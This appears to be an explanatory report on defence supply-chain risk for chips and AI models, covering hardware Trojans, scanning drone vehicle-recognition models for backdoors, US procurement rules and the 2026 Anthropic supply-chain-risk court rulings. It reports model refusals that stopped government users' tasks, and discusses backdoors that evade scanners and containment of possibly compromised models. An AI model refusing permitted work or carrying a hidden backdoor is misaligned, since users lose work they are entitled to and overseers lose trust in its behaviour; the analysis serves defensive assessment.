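There appears to be no well-documented public case of a foundry inserting a Trojan into a chip in a fielded weapon. The best-known candidate is a Syrian air-defence radar that failed to stop an Israeli air raid in 2007. In 2008, IEEE Spectrum reported speculation that a hidden "kill switch" in the radar's processors had disabled it. No one has produced such a processor, and electronic jamming or an attack on the radar's network could also explain the failure.

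One explanation is that such attacks are rare. Altering a chip takes years of preparation, and the attacker cannot easily choose which weapon receives it or correct a mistake afterwards. A foundry could also lose much of its business if a customer found the Trojan. An attacker can often get the same access more easily with a stolen password, as both LiteLLM attacks showed.

Hardware Trojans may exist but remain secret. Software is easier to examine because thousands of unrelated users run the same file and can take it apart without special equipment. Even so, several of the software attacks were discovered only because of a slow login or a crash. A dormant hardware Trojan might cause neither, and few owners would destroy working chips to look for one. A ministry that found one might keep the discovery secret to avoid revealing what it knew to an adversary.

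Governments have kept other kinds of hardware sabotage secret for a long time. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970 and sold weakened machines to governments for decades, even though some customers became suspicious. A 2010 NSA document that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 describes agency staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, adding hidden devices and resealing the boxes. These operations show that states are willing to tamper with hardware and can hide it from capable buyers, but they took place at the maker and in transit, so they do not show that foundries do the same.

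The lack of public cases is better evidence against widespread sabotage than against a few carefully targeted attacks, and its strength depends on how likely a Trojan is to become known. Suppose, for illustration, that each Trojan has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that the public knew of none would be 60 per cent if ten existed, but only 0.6 per cent if 100 existed. If each Trojan instead had a 1 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a 37 per cent chance that all 100 remained secret.

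## How defence buyers assess supply-chain risk

The drone's contractor has to decide whether to install this accelerator and this model based on whatever tests, records and intelligence it can get, even though no one has established whether foundries insert Trojans. American defence buyers have a written procedure for such decisions, and several laws let them exclude a supplier altogether.

### The procedure

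NIST's main guide to the subject is Special Publication 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*. It divides the work into framing the risk (deciding what matters and how much risk is acceptable), assessing it, responding to it and monitoring the result. Defence instruction 5200.44, which dates from 2012, applies similar thinking to weapons and other national security systems. For a single system, the two documents lead to roughly these steps:

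1. **Find the critical components.** The programme lists the functions the mission depends on and traces each one to the hardware, software and firmware that perform it. Defence guidance ranks failures from level I, which ends the mission, to level IV, which hardly matters.
2. **Rate the threat.** The programme considers who could alter each critical component and would want to. It can ask the Defense Intelligence Agency for a report on the supplier.
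3. **Rate the vulnerability.** This depends on how easily someone could make the change and how likely the buyer would be to miss it.
4. **Rate the consequence.** Engineers estimate what the mission would lose.
5. **Respond.** The programme can avoid the component, replace it, test it, isolate it or monitor it, and a named official accepts the risk that remains.

A component can be critical even if it does not perform the function itself. The drone's camera firmware does not do the image recognition, but an attacker could use it to add a trigger to every picture, so it belongs on the list too.

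### The accelerator and the model

The drone's accelerator and pretrained model are both level I components, because the drone is useless for reconnaissance without either. An assessment might look like this:

| | Accelerator | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Staff at the design firm, foundry or distributor | Anyone who supplied training data, or who could change the file in the repository |
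| Vulnerability | Imaging destroys the chip and needs a layout file the buyer lacks | Scanners find backdoors like those they know, and may miss others |
| Consequence | Every drone with the chip could fail at once | Every drone could overlook one type of vehicle |
| Avoid or replace | Choose a chip from another foundry | Train from a different public model, or from nothing |
| Test | Check markings, X-ray a sample, run long electrical tests | Run scanners from several developers |
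| Isolate | Block unexpected radio traffic | Let the model flag vehicles but not select targets |
| Monitor | Compare failure rates between batches | Have people recheck a sample of pictures |

Programmes often rate a risk's likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and place the result on a grid. Suppose two assessors read the same evidence and agree that a Trojan in the accelerator would have a consequence of 5. One rates its likelihood at 1, because nobody has publicly confirmed a foundry Trojan in a fielded weapon. The other rates it at 3, because the foundry is within reach of a hostile state and the buyer could not detect a change to the chip. If the programme multiplies the ratings, the scores are 5 and 15. With a threshold of 10 for taking action, the programme would install the chip under the first assessment and look for another under the second.

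Multiplying the ratings also gives a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare loss of the whole fleet (1 × 5), although few commanders would regard them as equal.

Assessors who disagree about whether a model contains a backdoor can still disagree widely after scanning it. For example, a scanner might miss half of all backdoors and raise false alarms on 5 per cent of clean models. If an assessor initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000, a clean scan lowers it to about 1 in 1,900. An assessor who starts at 1 in 10 ends at about 1 in 18. The initial estimate affects the final one far more than the scan does, and it comes from intelligence, experience and temperament. The calculation is still useful because assessors have to write down their initial estimates, which others can then challenge.

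### Current American rules

The Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), is the most detailed new rule on software. It took effect on 8 September. All software on the department's networks and systems must have machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how it was built and how secure it is. Each part of the department must keep an accurate software bill of materials (SBOM) for its software, including firmware, and produce signed build records. Vendors must report critical vulnerabilities by a deadline that the department's chief information officer sets.

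The instruction also says that before buyers use outside software, they must consider technical support, the source of the download, further dependencies, the developer's security practices, signatures and reproducible builds, and whether an adversary could own, fund or control the project. For open-source software, they must also distinguish projects run by established foundations from those controlled by a few individuals. This distinction would have drawn attention to XZ Utils, which had very few maintainers, but would not have shown that one of them was an impostor.

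When developers use AI to write or test software, the instruction requires them to document which models they used, in which versions, and any important datasets. That rule covers a coding assistant that wrote part of the drone's flight program, but does not clearly cover the vehicle recogniser, which is part of the product. The definition of covered software does not mention model weights. The instruction also requires performance benchmarks before and after AI is deployed, but a backdoored model can do well on those.

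Research and prototype software is exempt until it enters acquisition or operational use, and units can apply for exceptions. The Department of War has left the evidence formats to a separate website, so the effect of the requirements depends heavily on what its officials accept there.

Congress addressed models more directly in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as model tampering and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that supply AI to the department, including protection against counterfeit parts and poisoned data. The department must then write this framework into contracts. Section 1532 excludes AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from certain other companies with ties to China, Russia, Iran or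 North Korea, but allows waivers for purposes such as research. The first two sections mostly assign tasks to the department, so their value depends on the resulting contract terms.

A presidential order of July 2026 will require contractors to trace every component, including software, back to raw materials, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump authorizes use of AI for defense supply chain mapping*. The Secretary has 180 days, until about January 2027, to write the guidance for this. Contractors will submit an "indentured" bill of materials, a nested list that shows which parts go into which assemblies. The order also restricts waivers of an existing ban on sensitive materials from adversary countries. Contractors that want a waiver can propose a plan to fix their supply chains, and those that mislead the government about the plan risk prosecution.

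Such a list would show that the drone's motors depend on magnets from a single country, which matters if that country stops exporting them. It would be little help in detecting tampering, because knowing where a foundry bought its metals does not reveal whether its staff altered the accelerator's circuit.

### The United Kingdom, NATO and China

The UK's Defence Standard 05-138 sets a supplier's security requirements according to the risk of the contract, and a separate standard covers avoiding counterfeit parts. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) makes named people responsible for an AI system throughout its life. The Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers bar a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds. The UK system resembles the American one but relies less on lists of banned companies and more on case-by-case decisions.

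NATO buys relatively little itself and leaves most assessment of supply-chain risk to its members. Its quality standards help them share the work. Under one agreement, a German government inspector can examine a factory in Germany on behalf of a Dutch buyer. This saves effort, but the buyer depends on the ally's judgement of how much checking is enough. Quality inspectors also look for poor workmanship rather than sabotage.

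China has moved towards replacing foreign technology. A state testing body publishes lists of "secure and reliable" processors and operating systems for official buyers, and the first list, in December 2023, contained only Chinese products. In May 2023 the internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American memory company. It cited serious security risks but published no technical evidence. The Chinese military's own purchasing rules are largely secret, so outsiders cannot compare them properly with American ones.

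### Excluding suppliers by ownership or origin

The best argument for excluding certain suppliers is that tests cannot find a well-made alteration, so a buyer should remove the opportunity to make one. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. An honest Chinese chip company might have no legal way to refuse a request to change a design, so its good record would not protect the buyer. Exclusion is also easy to apply, because a purchasing clerk can check a supplier's name against a list but cannot check a chip layout.

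Since 2019 Congress has barred the US military from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or gimbals, with some exceptions. From December 2027, another law is due to bar federal agencies from buying certain electronics that contain chips from three Chinese makers.

A supplier's country of origin is a poor guide to whether its product has been tampered with. Attackers compromised software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and another attacker used LiteLLM's own release system. The pagers that exploded in Lebanon carried a Taiwanese brand. A spy service that wanted to reach an American buyer would use a supplier from a country the buyer trusted, just as the CIA used a Swiss maker of cipher machines to spy on other governments.

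Origin is also hard to define and trace. An American company may design an accelerator, have it made in Taiwan and package it in Malaysia. An American contractor may deliver a fine-tuned version of a Chinese open-weight model, in which case most of the file's contents come from China. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters after the manufacturer found that a magnet in each contained an alloy from China. The department concluded that the magnet could neither transmit information nor harm the aircraft, and granted a waiver. The origin rule worked, in that someone eventually found the alloy, but it did not address the magnet's integrity.

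### Buying from accredited domestic makers

To reduce the risk of a Trojan being inserted at a foundry, the Defense Department began a trusted foundry programme in the early 2000s, at first with IBM. A department laboratory, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, accredits companies that use security-cleared staff and guard chips throughout production. Instruction 5200.44 required programmes to use accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for military use. Unlike testing, domestic production also helps if a war cuts off imports.

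The main difficulty is that the military buys a tiny share of the world's chips, too little to pay for the newest factories. IBM transferred its chip business to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes. For much of the programme's life, designers had to choose between an accredited foundry and the latest technology. A 2024 award to Intel of up to $3 billion was meant to change this by establishing secure production of advanced chips in the United States.

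Even a good domestic foundry would not help with most purchases, because nearly all the chips in defence applications, including the drone's accelerator, are off-the-shelf products. Accreditation covers the factory's procedures, not each chip. A cleared employee can still be a spy, and guarding the factory does not remove a Trojan already in the chip's layout.

### Demanding evidence from any supplier

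Buyers can assess a component by examining it and its records, whatever the supplier's nationality. This approach catches ordinary defects as well as sabotage, and it gives every supplier a reason to improve. Instruction 8430.01 largely follows it for software, although foreign influence remains one of the instruction's risk factors.

From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury examined the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. Huawei paid for the centre, and the British government oversaw its work. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. Reviewers had found serious engineering faults, which officials blamed on poor practice, not on the Chinese state. They also had trouble showing that the source code they read produced the software in the network. Wheeler's compiler test and reproducible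 builds address this problem.

In 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions were about to force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and officials thought they could no longer check the redesigned equipment. Inspectors had had unusually good access to Huawei's products for a decade and had found many faults, but they still could not rule out that something was hidden.

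The proofs about undetectable backdoors suggest that more investigation would not settle whether a supplier had tampered with a model. Buyers can use evidence to show that a supplier is careless or that someone swapped a file, but not to prove that a capable supplier is innocent. Small companies may also find the paperwork so expensive that they stop selling to the military, which leaves buyers with fewer suppliers.

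### Assuming compromise and containing it

A buyer that cannot find every altered component can design the system to limit the harm any one of them can do. The recogniser could suggest targets but have no connection to the weapon. A separate, simpler chip could keep the drone inside an agreed area whatever the accelerator calculates. A filter could block any message that is not a picture or a position report. These measures work against both unforeseen sabotage and unintentional errors.

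Using different suppliers limits the damage one compromised component can do. If half the fleet uses a different accelerator and a different model, one Trojan cannot disable every drone. Two recognisers can also be used to check each other. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised and the risks are independent, the probability that both are compromised is 1 in 10,000. But if half of each recogniser's risk comes from a shared source, such as a foundry or a public dataset, the probability is about 1 in 200.

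Separately developed systems often fail for the same reasons. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 teams or individuals write the same program independently and ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Two vehicle recognisers trained on similar pictures would probably make many of the same mistakes.

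The more fundamental objection is that containment cannot protect the buyer from a component that does its main job wrongly. The drone's recogniser has to decide what is in the picture, and if it overlooks one type of tank, it breaks no rule and sends no forbidden message. A person could review every picture, but then the model would add little. The parts that contain the component must also be trustworthy, and on a small drone each one adds weight and uses power.

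These approaches suit different parts of the drone. Exclusion makes the most sense for parts that tests check least well, such as the accelerator's circuit. Evidence works best for software files, which a buyer can hash and rebuild. Containment matters most for the model, because altering a model is easy and it is hard to show that no one has tampered with it.

### What the audits found

Auditors have repeatedly found that programmes skip the early steps of the assessment. In 2018 the Defense Department's Inspector General examined the supply chain of the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of missile-warning satellites. The Air Force had not identified all the critical components, and its requests for intelligence on suppliers were incomplete. Any later scores would have been unreliable, because a programme cannot rate the threat to a chip it has not listed.

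A 2019 audit by the same office examined small purchases made with government payment cards. It found that in one year Army and Air Force staff had bought at least $32.8 million of commercial electronics with known security risks, including Lenovo computers and GoPro cameras. These purchases bypassed the procedure because nobody had to assess the items as part of a weapons programme.

GAO has assessed agencies against seven basic practices for managing supply-chain risk, such as having a strategy and reviewing suppliers before signing contracts. In 2020 it reported that 14 of 23 civilian agencies had adopted none of them. In 2023 the Defense Department had four fully in place and three partly. But a department can adopt a practice without detecting any problems, as the mandatory reporting of counterfeits showed.

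None of these audits measured whether the rules reduce tampering. Auditors check whether a document exists and whether staff followed it, because nobody knows how many altered components exist. GAO's undercover purchases of fake parts came closest to testing effectiveness. An inspector general could go further by giving a willing programme a few components with planted changes, as the TrojAI evaluators did with models, and counting how many the programme caught. It is too early for audits of Instruction 8430.01 or the July order.

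### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Two American statutes let the Secretary of War exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Before 2026, most readers would have thought both were about sabotage. A dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how far they apply beyond that.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
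| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | The same first two acts, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Main safeguards | Consultation, a written decision and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in an emergency |
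| Where Anthropic sued | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Under both statutes, the Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes on 3 March.

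A separate question was whether the President could extend the ban to the whole government. Lawfare pointed out that a government-wide exclusion under the 2018 Act that contains section 4713 would also need orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence.

### The district court's ruling

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The order is unusually informative about how the department had assessed the risk. The whole justification was a four-page memorandum dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department's regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence.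 The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as not renewing the contract.

The memorandum warned of backdoors and said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. The installed model does not change until it is replaced with a new one, which the department and its contractors test first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

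That danger is technically real, since the department's tests could miss a backdoor. But it applies to every company that trains models for the military, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from the other companies in its public criticism and its refusal to accept the contract terms.

Judge Lin held that section 3252 applies to covert acts, not to open disagreement about a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon remained free to buy from another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, observers expected the government to appeal.

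### The appeals court's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They relied on three facts: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

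The majority also read the statute broadly. It reasoned that "manipulate" can mean simply to control something skilfully, so the law does not require a bad motive or secrecy. According to the opinion, as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it believed the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on the company's opinions.

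Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as describing hostile and deceptive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product becomes a supply-chain risk if the department finds the limits unreasonable. Software licences commonly contain limits, so that reading could affect many contractors.

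The two courts could reach different results partly because one statute refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person". Lin also stressed that the two disputed limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, while the appeals court stressed the behaviour trained into the model. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company may train a model to refuse certain requests and still be unable to switch it off once it is installed. But the refusals in the record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, so they are weak evidence about the version made for national security users. Lin also found that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve them.

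The appeals judges were also concerned about unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the risk that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail. That is a reasonable worry for a commander, but it concerns whether a model is fit for the mission, since an authentic, unaltered copy of Claude with a complete record of its origin could still refuse an order.

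In American law, "supply-chain risk" therefore covers more than tampering, at least while the September ruling stands. It can include a vendor's built-in restrictions and terms of use. No one in the case showed that there was a backdoor or an altered file. When a supplier has this label, a buyer should ask which risk the government found.

The scope of the first designation also fits poorly with a fear of sabotaged software. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write code for a national security system. If the department had expected Claude to sabotage its work, that code would have been an obvious way to do so.

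The drone's contractor should settle who will control a model before buying it. The contractor can test what the model refuses to do, keep its own copy of the weights, and find out whether the vendor can change or withdraw the model later. These checks are easier than looking for a backdoor, because the vendor has no reason to hide the answers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law requires. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a narrower law. The case was still open in mid-November, according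 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
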